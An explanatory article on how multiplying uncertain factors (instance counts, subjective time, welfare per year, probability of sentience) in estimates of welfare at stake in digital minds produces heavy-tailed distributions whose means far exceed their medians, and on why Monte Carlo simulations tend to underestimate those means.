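# Heavy tails when multiplying uncertain factors in digital welfare estimates

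## What a digital welfare estimate multiplies

A digital welfare estimate is an estimate of the total welfare at stake in digital minds, meaning computer systems that have, or are serious candidates for having, experiences or interests that matter morally. Nobody can measure this total directly, so researchers break it into factors, such as the number of systems and the time each one spends running, guess at each factor and multiply the guesses. Each guess may be wrong by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. Multiplying such uncertain factors gives a very lopsided distribution, whose mean can be thousands of times its median.

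Estimates of this kind bear on how much attention digital welfare deserves. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, forecasting, philosophy and related fields. The paper presents their forecasts as evidence on how much research and governance should prepare for digital minds.

Authors count different things as digital minds. The philosophers Mogensen, Saad and Butlin define a digital mind as a conscious individual whose psychological states arise from computation in an inorganic material. Caviola and Saad also require a capacity for subjective experience, and they told their respondents to consider only systems whose capacity for welfare roughly equals or exceeds a typical human's. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) does not require consciousness.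 He counts systems that show enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to navigate an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence.

The definition of what is being counted determines where uncertainty about sentience enters the estimate. Shiller counts a companion chatbot with steady goals and a personality even if it feels nothing, so anyone who wants a welfare total from his numbers has to account for the probability of sentience separately. If the definition requires consciousness, the count already reflects doubt about sentience, and discounting it again for sentience would apply that doubt twice.

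### The product formula

With the probability of sentience as a separate factor, the estimate takes this form:

**expected welfare at stake per calendar year = p × N × T × w**

Here p is the probability that the systems are sentient, meaning that they can have experiences that feel good or bad. N is the number of separately running systems, or instances. T is the number of subjective years an average instance experiences in one calendar year, and w is the welfare at stake in one of those subjective years, relative to a year of a typical human life. The product is in human-equivalent years, where one human-equivalent year is the welfare at stake in a year of a typical human life. If 1,000 sentient instances each run for half the year at human speed, and a subjective year matters a fifth as much for them as for a human, the total is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 100 human-equivalent years. If the probability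 that they are sentient is only 10%, the expected total is 10.

Shiller uses a shorter product to compare different kinds of system. He multiplies the number of systems by their hours of operation per year and by a "mindedness" score. To get the score, he rates each of the five traits from 1 to 3, adds the ratings, squares the sum and divides by 225, so the maximum score is 1. He squares the sum because he thinks the traits reinforce one another. A robot pet that is active for three hours a day and scores 0.87 has a weight of about 950. A virtual pet scores 0.54 and runs for only 5 to 100 hours a year, which gives it a weight between 3 and 54. One robot pet therefore weighs as much as roughly 18 to 350 virtual pets.

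Discussions of digital minds nevertheless focus on the head count (N) and the probability of consciousness, and often omit how much welfare an individual would have if it were conscious (w). This matters because w multiplies the total just as N does, so an error of a factor of 1,000 in either one changes the total by the same factor. Shiller's score can't be used to estimate w. Each of its five ratings is at least 1, so the minimum score is 25/225, or 0.11, and the most and least minded systems on his scale differ only ninefold. The score measures how strongly a system shows certain traits, and the intensity of its experiences, if it has any, could vary far more than that.

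### Why each factor is so uncertain

The probability of sentience depends on unsettled theories of consciousness, some of which rule out digital minds altogether. Mogensen and colleagues cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested in 2023 that a probability of 5–10% might be reasonable for the language models of the time, and at least 25% for systems of the following decade. In the survey by Caviola and Saad, the median probability that someone will have created a digital mind by 2030 was 20%. One respondent used 0.1% as a lower bound, a figure that Jeff Sebo and Robert Long had defended as deliberately conservative. The median is 200 times that figure. These forecasts are about whether at least one digital mind will exist by a given date, which is an easier condition to meet than a whole population of systems being sentient.

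The number of instances is uncertain partly because it depends on what counts as one. One model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and Shiller chooses to count each friend. Future demand is also unknown, and his two estimation methods together give a range from millions to tens of billions of digital minds. In one method, which starts from the world's supply of computing power, the number of instances is itself a product of uncertain factors. As an illustration, Shiller supposes that the AI chips in existence in 2050 could perform 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations a second and that 0.1% of this capacity runs digital minds. That share would support 20,000 minds at a time if each needs 10^18 operations a second, or 20 million if each needs 10^15. The share is also uncertain, and Shiller allows it to range from 0.001% to 10%.

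Joe Carlsmith's preferred estimate of the computation needed to match the human brain is 10^15 operations a second, though he calls the topic "really messy" in *Video and transcript of talk on AI welfare*. The estimate can also be used to convert computation into subjective time. On this estimate, one training run of a frontier model uses as much computation as more than a thousand years of human experience. If the true requirement were ten times higher, the same run would correspond to a tenth as many years.

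Subjective time varies widely between uses. Shiller assumes 5 to 100 hours of activity a year for a virtual pet, six hours a week for a virtual friend, and ten subjective years per calendar year for a virtual researcher, which would run continuously and faster than a human thinks. The researcher would have about 17,500 times as much subjective time as the least active pet. Mogensen and colleagues point to still faster cases, in which a digital mind packs many lifetimes into a few hours. But welfare might depend on objective rather than experienced duration, a consideration Caviola and Saad collected from their respondents. In that case, no instance could accumulate more than one year of welfare in a calendar year, however fast it ran.

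There is hardly any evidence about welfare per subjective year. Mogensen and colleagues note that digital minds might have deeper or more intense experiences than any animal, because designers could create kinds of minds that natural selection never produced. Caviola and Saad asked about "super-beneficiaries", systems with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, and most respondents doubted that these would contribute much to the total within the first ten years. One respondent expected the first systems to be large numbers of simple minds, with some experience but much less capacity for welfare than a human. Others questioned whether human and machine welfare can be compared on one scale at all, which an analyst who multiplies by w assumes.

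### Distributions, means and medians

A point estimate is one number for an unknown quantity, such as "100 million instances", with no indication of how far off it may be. A credence distribution expresses uncertainty by spreading probability over the possible values. For example, an analyst might assign a 20% probability to each of five counts: 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion. There is only one true count, and the spread describes the analyst's uncertainty about it, not variation in the world, such as the difference between a company that runs few instances and one that runs many. The two are easy to confuse in the case of T, because digital pets and digital researchers do run for different lengths of time. But T is the average over the whole population, and the analyst is unsure of that average partly because nobody knows which uses will dominate.

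The five counts span four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Their median, which the true figure is equally likely to exceed or fall below, is 100 million. Their mean, or expected value, is the sum of each value multiplied by its probability. It is about 2.2 billion, or 22 times the median, and the top value alone contributes 2 billion of that. If the analyst raised the top value from 10 billion to 100 billion, the median would stay at 100 million, but the mean would rise to about 20 billion.

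Percentiles extend the idea of the median to other probabilities. The analyst assigns an 80% chance to a count of 1 billion or less, so 1 billion is the 80th percentile. A 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th and leaves a 5% chance on each side.

A distribution with only five values is crude. A smoother choice for a positive quantity that may be wrong by several orders of magnitude is the lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. If a lognormal count has a 90% interval from 10^6 to 10^10, its exponent follows a bell curve centred at 8. The median is therefore 10^8, and the true count is as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it. The count has a 29% chance of lying between 10 million and 100 million and the same chance of lying between 100 million and 1 billion. The second range is ten times as wide as the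 first, so values above the median tend to be much further from it than values below, which makes the mean higher than the median.

Two quantities are independent if learning the value of one would not change a person's credences about the other. The probabilities of separate claims about them can then be multiplied. If the count has a 5% chance of exceeding 10 billion and T, independently, has a 5% chance of exceeding 1, the chance of both is 0.25%, or one in 400.

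### The worked example

The example below uses invented round numbers, not forecasts, to make the arithmetic easy to follow. All three factors are lognormal and independent.

| Factor | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of instances (N) | 1 million | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Subjective years per instance per calendar year (T) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Welfare per subjective year, human = 1 (w) | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |

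At the low end of T, an average instance is active for about 88 hours a year, and at the high end it runs without a break at human speed. At the low end of w, a thousand subjective years matter as much as one human year. The probability of sentience is 10%, but the calculations leave it out until the section on zeros and limits, because a 90% chance that the total is exactly zero needs separate treatment. Until then, every figure is an estimate of how much welfare is at stake if the systems are sentient. That later section also covers whether their lives go well or badly.

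Treating the factors as independent is a simplification. A fixed supply of computing power can run a few elaborate minds or many simple ones, so a very high N may go with a low w. Shiller also expects some of the most numerous digital minds, such as characters in games, to lead short or intermittent lives. Negative correlations like these would make the largest totals less likely than the example implies. Cheap computing power could have the reverse effect by letting operators run more instances and run each one longer.

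Multiplying the three medians gives 100 million × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 million human-equivalent years per calendar year, as much as is at stake for a million people. The three low ends multiply to 10, and the three high ends to 100 billion, more than ten times the present human population. Neither extreme is likely. The chance that all three factors exceed their 95th percentiles is one in 8,000.

To see the totals in between, an analyst can run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor at random from its distribution, multiplies the draws, records the product and repeats the process many times. Three rounds might go as follows:

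- 300 million instances × 0.05 subjective years × 0.4 = 6 million human-equivalent years.
- 20 million instances × 0.5 subjective years × 0.002 = 20,000 human-equivalent years.
- 2 billion instances × 0.2 subjective years × 3 = 1.2 billion human-equivalent years.

The median of these three totals is 6 million and their mean is 402 million, which is not close to any of the three. Running many more rounds would reduce the effect of chance, but the mean and the median would still be far apart. An adviser with one line to tell a funder how much welfare is at stake has to decide whether to report the median, the mean, or only a range.

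## How multiplication widens and skews the uncertainty

Multiplying just two uncertain numbers is enough to create a gap between the mean and the median. Suppose two independent factors are each equally likely to be 2 or ½. Their product has a 25% chance of being 4, a 50% chance of being 1 and a 25% chance of being ¼. The median is 1, but the mean is about 1.56, because 4 is 3 above the median while ¼ is only ¾ below it.

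The gap grows with the number of factors. Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes*, a page of simulation exercises, uses the same two values with 20 factors. The most probable product is still 1, but the mean is 1.25^20, or about 87, and the product has a 94% chance of falling below the mean. If the 20 numbers were added instead, the mean and the most probable total would both be 25.

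### Why the squares of the widths add

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. For the three uncertain factors of the worked example,

log(N × T × w) = log N + log T + log w.

A base-10 logarithm measures orders of magnitude, so the logarithm of 100 million is 8 and the logarithm of 0.1 is −1. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, so an analyst who expresses the uncertainty in each factor in orders of magnitude can combine those uncertainties using the ordinary rules for sums.

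The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. If a and b are the signed distances of two factors' logarithms from their means, the squared distance of the logarithms' sum from its own mean is (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. When the factors are independent, positive and negative values of ab cancel on average, so the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances.

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and the 90% interval of any bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide. For a lognormal factor, the width k (the number of orders of magnitude in its 90% interval) is therefore proportional to the standard deviation of its logarithm. The squares of the widths add just as the variances do:

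**k = √(k₁² + k₂² + k₃² + …)**

In the worked example, the number of instances has a width of 4, subjective years per instance a width of 2, and welfare per subjective year a width of 4. The width of their product is √(16 + 4 + 16) = √36 = 6.

Adding the widths directly would give 10, the width of the range from the product of the low ends to the product of the high ends. That range has a 99.4% chance of containing the true total, so it is much too wide for a 90% interval. Errors in independent factors partly offset one another, and a total near either end usually requires all three factors to be far off in the same direction.

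Squaring also gives the widest factors most of the influence. Subjective years contribute only 4 of the 36 units in the sum, so learning that factor exactly would reduce the width of the product only from 6 to 5.7. Learning the welfare per subjective year exactly would reduce it to 4.5.

Risk analysts have used this shortcut for decades. Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, pointed out that a product of lognormal uncertainties can be worked out on a desk calculator, without Monte Carlo simulation. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* includes a toxicology estimate of the concentration of the solvent PCE that would affect one person in 100. The estimate depends on two quantities whose 95th percentiles are 1.89 and 4.3 times their medians. The 95th percentile of the result is 4.88 times its median, whereas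 multiplying the two ratios would give 8.1.

By the same rule, uncertainty about digital minds builds up quickly even within a single factor. In Shiller's estimate from computing power, the share of capacity that runs digital minds ranges over four orders of magnitude, and his two illustrative figures for the computation each mind needs are three orders of magnitude apart. He did not present these ranges as 90% intervals. If an analyst treated them that way and assumed the two quantities were independent and lognormal, the instance count would have a width of √(16 + 9) = 5 orders of magnitude, compared with the 4 assumed in the worked example, even without including uncertainty about the total supply of chips.

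Positive correlation between factors widens the product's distribution further, because the factors tend to be high or low together. This adds covariance terms that would be zero if the factors were independent. In its guidance, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells analysts to discuss any moderate or strong correlation between inputs and to account for its effect on the output.

### From the width to the mean

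The width of a lognormal also determines how far its mean lies above its median. The formula uses sigma, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. A 90% interval that spans k orders of magnitude spans 3.29 standard deviations, and one order of magnitude is 2.303 units on the natural-log scale, so

**sigma = 2.303k / 3.29 ≈ 0.70k**

An estimate ten times the median is as likely as one a tenth of the median, and the two average about 5 times the median. Estimates a thousand times the median and a thousandth of it are also equally likely, and they average about 500 times the median. The mean combines all such pairs, weighted by their likelihood, so it rises as a larger sigma puts more weight on the distant pairs.

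To find the exact ratio, write the quantity as m × e^(σz). Here m is the median, σ is sigma, and z follows a standard bell curve, whose height at each point is e^(−z²/2) / √(2π). The ratio of the mean to the median is the average of e^(σz), which equals the area under e^(σz) multiplied by the bell curve. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Multiplying the two exponentials adds their exponents, which gives σz − z²/2.
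2. Completing the square turns this into σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2.
3. The second term describes a bell curve of the same shape centred on σ instead of 0. The area under it is still 1, so only the constant e^(σ²/2) remains.

**mean / median = exp(sigma² / 2) ≈ exp(0.245k²)**

This agrees with Gibert (2024), *Information theory, Signal Analysis and Inverse Problem*, which gives the mean of a lognormal with median m as m exp(σ²/2). The table applies this formula to different widths, and its last column gives the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, 10^(k/2), for comparison.

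| Width k (orders of magnitude) | Sigma | Mean / median | 95th percentile / median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 9 | 32 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 50 | 100 |
| 6 | 4.2 | about 6,800 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 5.6 | about 6.4 million | 10,000 |

At a width of one order of magnitude, the choice between mean and median hardly matters. The ratio of mean to median then grows very fast as the width increases, because its exponent is proportional to the square of the width. Doubling the width from 4 to 8 orders of magnitude raises the 95th percentile from 100 to 10,000 times the median, and the mean from 50 to more than six million times the median.

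On the log scale, a lognormal's mean lies sigma/2 standard deviations above the median, and its 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median. The two are equal when sigma is 3.29, which corresponds to a width of about 4.7. For any wider lognormal, the mean is above the 95th percentile and therefore outside the 90% interval.

The mean of a product can be much larger than its median even when no single factor is very uncertain. For example, ten independent factors with a width of 2 each have a combined width of only 6.3, but the mean of their product is about 18,000 times its median.

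### The worked example

The 90% interval for the total is six orders of magnitude wide, running from 1,000 to 1 billion human-equivalent years around a median of 1 million. The three widths make the mean about 6,800 times the median, or 6.8 billion, which is nearly seven times the top of the interval. The true total has slightly less than a 2% chance of being that high.

| Quantity | Median | Width | Mean |
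|---|---|---|---|
| Number of instances | 100 million | 4 | 5.0 billion |
| Subjective years per instance per calendar year | 0.1 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Welfare per subjective year, human = 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Total, in human-equivalent years | 1 million | 6 | 6.8 billion |

The medians in the table multiply to the median of the total and the means multiply to its mean, for different reasons.

The mean of the product equals the product of the means because the factors are independent. To calculate the mean of a product, the analyst multiplies the values in each possible combination, weights each result by the probability of that combination, and adds up the weighted results. Because independent probabilities multiply, this total equals the product of one sum per factor, and each of those sums is that factor's mean. This works for any distribution that has a finite mean, lognormal or not.

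The median of the product equals the product of the medians here because the factors are lognormal. The logarithm of each factor is symmetric around the logarithm of its median, and a sum of independent symmetric quantities is symmetric around the sum of their centres. The rule can fail with other distributions. Suppose two independent factors each have a 60% chance of being 1 and a 40% chance of being 10. Each has a median of 1, but their product has a 36% chance of being 1, a 48% chance of being 10 and a 16% chance of being 100, so its median is 10.

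An analyst who multiplies "best guesses" should therefore say whether they are medians or means. Multiplying the medians of lognormal factors gives the median of the product, while multiplying their means gives its mean. In the example, an analyst who uses medians values a subjective year of digital life at a tenth of a human year, and one who uses means values it at five human years, although both have the same credence distribution.

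### When a product is lognormal

The calculation above is exact because it assumes that all three factors are lognormal. Real credences may have other shapes, and the usual argument for still treating their product as lognormal is the multiplicative central limit theorem. The ordinary central limit theorem implies that the sum of many independent quantities approximately follows a bell curve if none of them dominates, even when the individual quantities do not. Applied to logarithms, it implies that a product of many independent positive factors is approximately lognormal, provided that the logarithms have finite variances and none dominates.

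*Multiplicative Processes* (Nair, Wierman and Zwart, 2022) uses this theorem to help explain heavy tails. A heavy tail is an upper tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values keep an appreciable probability. Multiplying factors without heavy tails can produce one. Suppose a factor has a mean of 1 and exceeds any value t with probability e^(−t). Its chance of exceeding 100 is about 4 in 10^44. The product of two independent factors of this kind exceeds 100 whenever both exceed 10, which has a probability of e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion.

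The theorem is a weaker guide to the mean than to the interval. Shalizi (2009) explains in *How the Distributions Got Their Tails* that the centre of the distribution becomes lognormal much faster than the tails do. The theorem allows errors that are small relative to the sum of the logarithms, but these can become large multiplicative errors when the sum is converted back to an ordinary number. This matters for products with wide distributions because their means depend on the upper tail.

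Suppose the three factors in the worked example have a different shape, with every order of magnitude within a factor's range equally likely and values outside the range impossible. Each range is chosen so that the factor keeps the same 90% interval. The median of the total remains 1 million, and its 90% interval widens slightly, to between about 640 and 1.6 billion. But the mean falls to about 670 million, a tenth of the lognormal figure. With only three factors, an analyst cannot rely on the theorem to choose between these means.

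Having more factors does not help if one of them is far more uncertain than the rest. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) examines the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way. The paper measures each factor's uncertainty by its "log-uncertainty", the number of orders of magnitude it covers, which is a rougher counterpart of k. It uses 200 orders of magnitude for the fraction of habitable planets on which life arises, and 8.3 for the next most uncertain factor, how long civilisations last. Combining all seven as if they were widths gives about 200.2, so the other six together add only about 0.2.

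The shape of the result then depends mainly on that one factor. In Sandberg and colleagues' model, the fraction is usually either close to 1 or extremely small. They report that the logarithm of the final estimate looks like a mixture of two bell curves, because seven factors are too few to smooth out that fraction's two peaks. Fitting one lognormal to such a result would misplace both its median and its mean.

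### What happens when one factor becomes more certain

The mean depends on the widths, so better information about a factor can change the mean even if the factor's median stays the same. Suppose research narrows the 90% interval for the number of instances from four orders of magnitude to two (10 million to 1 billion) and leaves the median at 100 million. The width of the total falls from 6 orders of magnitude to √(4 + 4 + 16) = 4.9. The median total is still 1 million human-equivalent years, but the mean drops 19-fold, from 6.8 billion to about 360 million, entirely because the mean number of instances falls from 5.0 billion to 270 million.

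Widening a lognormal's interval around the same median raises its mean. An analyst who feels unsure about welfare per subjective year might extend its interval from 0.001–10 to 0.0001–100 to be cautious. The median stays at 0.1, but the mean total rises 134-fold, to about 910 billion, even though the analyst has learned nothing that favours a higher value.

The 19-fold reduction seems to break a basic rule of probability. An analyst's mean before an investigation must equal the probability-weighted average of the means they might hold afterwards. An analyst who expects the research to lower the mean on average should already have lowered it.

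The rule still holds because research usually changes the median. The analyst's five equally likely instance counts range from 1 million to 10 billion, with a mean of about 2.2 billion. If a study revealed the exact count, the new mean would have an 80% chance of being 1 billion or less and a 20% chance of being 10 billion. The increase in that last case is large enough to keep the average of the possible new means at about 2.2 billion.

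The same happens in the worked example. Before the research, the logarithm of the instance count has a squared width of 16. Afterwards, 4 of that remains, and the other 12 describes how far the median might move. The 90% interval for the new median is therefore √12, or about 3.5, orders of magnitude wide. The table shows how different findings would change the mean total, with the other two factors unchanged.

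| Finding, from lowest to highest | New median number of instances | New mean total, in human-equivalent years |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1.9 million | 6.6 million |
| 50th percentile | 100 million | 360 million |
| 89th percentile | 1.9 billion | 6.8 billion (unchanged) |
| 95th percentile | 5.4 billion | 19 billion |
| 99th percentile | 28 billion | 100 billion |

A study of instance numbers has an 89% chance of lowering the mean and an 11% chance of raising it. The median finding divides the mean by 19, and the 99th-percentile finding multiplies it by 15. Averaged over all possible findings, the new mean equals the old one, 6.8 billion. Although the study will probably lower the mean, a funder who lowered it in advance would be ignoring the few findings that would raise it greatly.

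## Which draws make up the mean, and why simulations miss them

The mean of a product can depend almost entirely on outcomes that hardly ever occur. Young (2009), in *Large deviations*, gives the extreme example of a product of independent factors that are each equally likely to be 0 or 2. The product is 0 unless every factor is 2. With 20 factors, there is a one in 1,048,576 chance that all of them are 2, which makes the product 1,048,576, so the mean is 1. A simulation of 10,000 draws has a 99% chance of producing only zeros, in which case the analyst would report a mean of 0.

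The same thing happens, less extremely, when the product is never zero. In the earlier example with 20 factors of 2 or ½, only 0.6% of the products contain 16 or more twos, but they account for 63% of the mean.

### How much of the mean comes from the top

For a lognormal, two formulas give the position of the mean and the share of it that comes from the largest values. Both use Φ(z), the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1.645) is 95%.

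On the log scale, the mean lies sigma/2 standard deviations above the median, so

**percentile of the mean = Φ(sigma / 2)**

The second formula follows from the earlier derivation of the mean, where weighting each value by its size shifted the bell curve up by sigma standard deviations without changing its shape. The share of the mean from totals more than z standard deviations above the median is therefore the area under the shifted curve above z.

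**share of the mean from draws above z = Φ(sigma − z)**

If the distribution is narrow, the shift is small and the mean comes mostly from ordinary draws, but if it is wide, the shifted curve barely overlaps the original.

| Width k | Percentile of the mean | Share from top 10% | Share from top 1% | Share from top 0.01% | Fraction of draws that supplies half the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76th | 55% | 18% | 1% | 1 in 12 |
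| 4 | 92nd | 94% | 68% | 18% | 1 in 390 |
| 6 | 98th | 99.8% | 97% | 68% | 1 in 75,000 |

The last column comes from setting the cutoff at sigma, because Φ(0) is one half. If the cutoff is set at the mean instead, the fraction of draws below it equals the share of the mean supplied by the draws above it. At a width of 6, the mean lies at the 98.2nd percentile, and the 1.8% of draws above it supply 98.2% of its value.

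*Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, by Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou, calculates the same shares for electric currents that leak through thin insulating layers. Small variations in a layer's thickness cause large, roughly lognormal variations in the current. Their curve fitted an existing simulation of transistor leakage, in which sigma was about 2.3, without any adjustable parameter. At that sigma, the top 1% of draws supply about half of the mean. The currents in a transistor all exist and add up, whereas the largest totals in a digital welfare estimate are only unlikely possibilities.

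### The worked example: half the mean from one draw in 75,000

Half of the worked example's mean of 6.8 billion human-equivalent years comes from totals above 46 trillion. That threshold is 46 million times the median and more than 5,000 times the present human population.

A total of 46 trillion is 7.66 orders of magnitude above the median, but no single factor has to be that extreme. On the log scale, the most probable way to reach this total divides the distance among the factors in proportion to their squared widths, 16 to 4 to 16.

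| Factor | Median | 95th percentile | Value in the most probable combination | Chance of a value at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of instances | 100 million | 10 billion | 254 billion | 1 in 390 |
| Subjective years per instance per calendar year | 0.1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 in 12 |
| Welfare per subjective year, human = 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 254 | 1 in 390 |

Such a world has about 30 digital minds for every living human. They run for most of the year, and each subjective year matters as much as 254 human years. With the other factors at their medians, the number of instances would have to reach 4.6 quadrillion to produce the same total, which has a chance of about one in 7 billion. Large totals come mainly from several factors being moderately extreme at once.

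The mean is therefore very sensitive to the assumption that the factors are independent. Suppose limited computing power gives the logarithms of the number of instances and of welfare per subjective year a correlation of −0.5, while each factor keeps its own distribution. The median total is still 1 million, but the mean falls 50-fold, from 6.8 billion to about 130 million. Half of the mean depends on combinations like 254 billion instances that each have such intense experiences, but an analyst may think carefully about each factor's 90% interval without ever considering whether these combinations are possible.

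### What a run of 10,000 draws reports

Monte Carlo simulation estimates the median of the worked example well. In nine out of ten runs of 10,000 draws, the simulated median lies between 920,000 and 1.09 million. The simulated mean is far less reliable:

- The median run gives a mean of about 3.2 billion, just under half of the true 6.8 billion.
- About five runs in six come out below the true mean.
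- Nine out of ten runs fall between roughly 1.5 billion and 14 billion.
- About one run in a hundred gives more than seven times the true mean.

The simulation is unbiased, meaning that the average over infinitely many runs would be exactly 6.8 billion. Most runs come out too low, but a few come out high enough to make up the difference.

A typical run falls short because it contains too few draws to reach the totals that matter. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a way to approximate the shortfall. The largest of n draws usually lies near the level that a single draw has a one-in-n chance of exceeding, so the run mainly captures the part of the mean that comes from totals below that level. For the worked example, the share formula gives these figures:

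| Draws in the run (n) | Share of the mean from totals below the one-in-n level |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 53% |
| 1 million | 71% |
| 10 million | 84% |
| 1 billion | 96% |

The median run of 10,000 draws gives more than the 32% in the table because it usually contains a draw or two near or above the one-in-10,000 level. But seven runs in eight contain no draws above 46 trillion, and those draws supply half the mean.

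When such a draw occurs, the running average jumps. If the average after 10,000 draws is 3.2 billion and the next draw is 46 trillion, the average rises to 7.8 billion. It then declines slowly as ordinary draws accumulate, until the next very large one. An analyst watching this decline could easily think the average is converging. Clark University's simulation exercises, which draw on a 1990 tutorial by Sidney Redner, describe the same sequence. At first the most probable outcomes dominate the simulation. With more trials, rare events appear and the averages fluctuate greatly. The averages converge only after many more trials.

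Romeo and colleagues measured this slow climb with a much narrower lognormal (median 1, sigma 1.5, mean 3.08). The most probable value of a single draw was 0.11, and the most probable value of the average rose towards 3.08 as they averaged more draws. They also found that, unless the lognormal is fairly narrow, averaging a few more draws at first makes the most probable value harder to determine, because occasional large draws spread out the results.

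A simulation's accuracy depends on the tail. The alternative factors described earlier make every order of magnitude in a limited range equally likely, so no total can exceed about 360 billion. With these factors, 10,000 draws estimate the mean with a standard error of about 8%.

### How many draws are enough

The usual way to choose a sample size starts from the variance. The standard error of a simulated mean, as a fraction of the true mean, is

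**relative standard error = √((exp(sigma²) − 1) / n)**

In the worked example, exp(sigma²) is about 46 million, so getting the standard error down to 10% of the mean takes about 4.6 billion draws. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is 68 times the mean.

Chatterjee and Diaconis study importance sampling, which estimates an average under a target distribution by drawing from another distribution and reweighting the draws. They argue that sample sizes based on the variance are often much larger than the method needs to perform well. Their main result is that the necessary and sufficient sample size is roughly e^L, where L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. L is the average log ratio of the target density to the sampling density, taken over the target distribution.

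The result also applies when a plain simulation is used to estimate a mean. The analyst draws from the original bell curve, but the target is the curve shifted up by sigma, because the mean depends on draws from that curve. For a given total, the target density divided by the original density equals the total divided by the mean. At the centre of the shifted curve, the total is exp(sigma²) times the median, or exp(sigma²/2) times the mean, so L is sigma²/2. The required sample size is therefore roughly exp(sigma²/2), which is also the ratio of the mean to the median. In the worked example, this is about 6,800 draws.

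That figure is only a rough guide at this scale. The theorem's margin depends on how much the logarithm of the ratio varies, and the logarithm's standard deviation here is sigma, or 4.2. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the sample size by 67, giving a range from about 100 to 450,000 draws.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with an exact condition. The paper proves it for estimates of small probabilities, but the proof relies only on positive weights that average 1, so it applies here too. The estimate converges if and only if a draw from the target distribution, divided by the sample size, becomes negligible compared with the quantity being estimated. In a run of 10,000 draws, a draw of 46 trillion adds 4.6 billion to the average, or 68% of the true mean. In a run of a million, it adds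 only 0.7%. But a draw one standard deviation higher is 67 times larger and would still add 45%, so a million draws are not enough either.

With about 47 million draws, totals below the one-in-n level supply 90% of the mean, and roughly two runs in three land within 10% of the true value. The variance rule requires about a hundred times as many draws because it also allows for runs that contain an extremely large draw. The appropriate rule depends on what the analyst wants to avoid. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) also uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to set the sample size on a logarithmic scale, but acknowledges that a conservative user might prefer the variance.

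### Checks that fail and checks that help

Analysts usually judge a simulated mean by its estimated standard error, which they calculate from the same draws. In the worked example, the median run of 10,000 would give a mean of about 3.2 billion with an estimated standard error of about 1 billion. The range within two standard errors of that mean, about 1.2 to 5.2 billion, excludes the true mean. The true standard error is about 460 billion. The estimate is far too small because the draws that account for most of the variance are even rarer than those that account for most of the mean.

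Chatterjee and Diaconis proved a general version of this problem. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will probably fall below the tolerance, however slowly the simulation really converges. Their upper limit on this size is about 2 × 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem is a conceptual objection with no direct practical use. They also demonstrated the failure by using 100 tosses of a fair coin to estimate an average for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small in runs of up to a million draws, which falsely suggested that the simulation had converged.

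They suggest checking the largest draw's share of the total instead. The analyst repeats the run several times, averages this share and accepts the sample size only if the average is below a threshold such as 1%. In a typical 10,000-draw run of the worked example, the largest draw makes up more than a quarter of the total. Getting the share below 1% would take more than a billion draws.

The simulated mean can be wrong even when the largest draw supplies only a small share of the total. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which one outcome out of N supplies half of the mean and all the others have the same small value. If N is a million, a run of 10,000 draws has a 99% chance of missing the large outcome. In a run that misses it, every draw is equal, so the largest supplies only 0.01% of the total, and the simulated mean is half the true one. A digital welfare model could have this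 structure if it included a one-in-a-million scenario with an astronomically large population. Repeating the simulation with different random seeds would not help, because nearly all of the runs would give the same wrong mean.

Repeating the simulation is more informative when the tail is smooth, as in the worked example. If the medians of the runs agree within a few per cent but the means differ several-fold, each run has enough draws to estimate the median but too few to estimate the mean. When the factors are independent, a more direct test is to compare the simulated mean with the product of the factors' means.

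### Calculating the mean more reliably

That product can also replace the simulated mean, and in the worked example it gives the exact figure. For correlated lognormal factors, the analyst can add the covariance terms to the squared width, sigma², and then apply exp(sigma²/2), as long as the logarithms jointly follow a bell curve.

If some factors have no convenient formula but all the factors are independent, the analyst can simulate each one separately and multiply the averages. About half a million draws of each factor give a standard error of 10% for the mean total, whereas averaging the products takes 4.6 billion draws to reach the same accuracy. Simulating the factors separately takes fewer draws because a very large draw of one factor no longer has to coincide with very large draws of the others. If the factors are correlated, multiplying their averages gives the wrong answer.

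Importance sampling can handle correlated factors and more complicated models. The analyst draws from the region that contributes most to the mean, then weights each draw by its probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one. In the worked example, the best sampling distribution keeps each factor's width but moves the medians to 254 billion instances, 0.71 subjective years and a welfare of 254 per subjective year.

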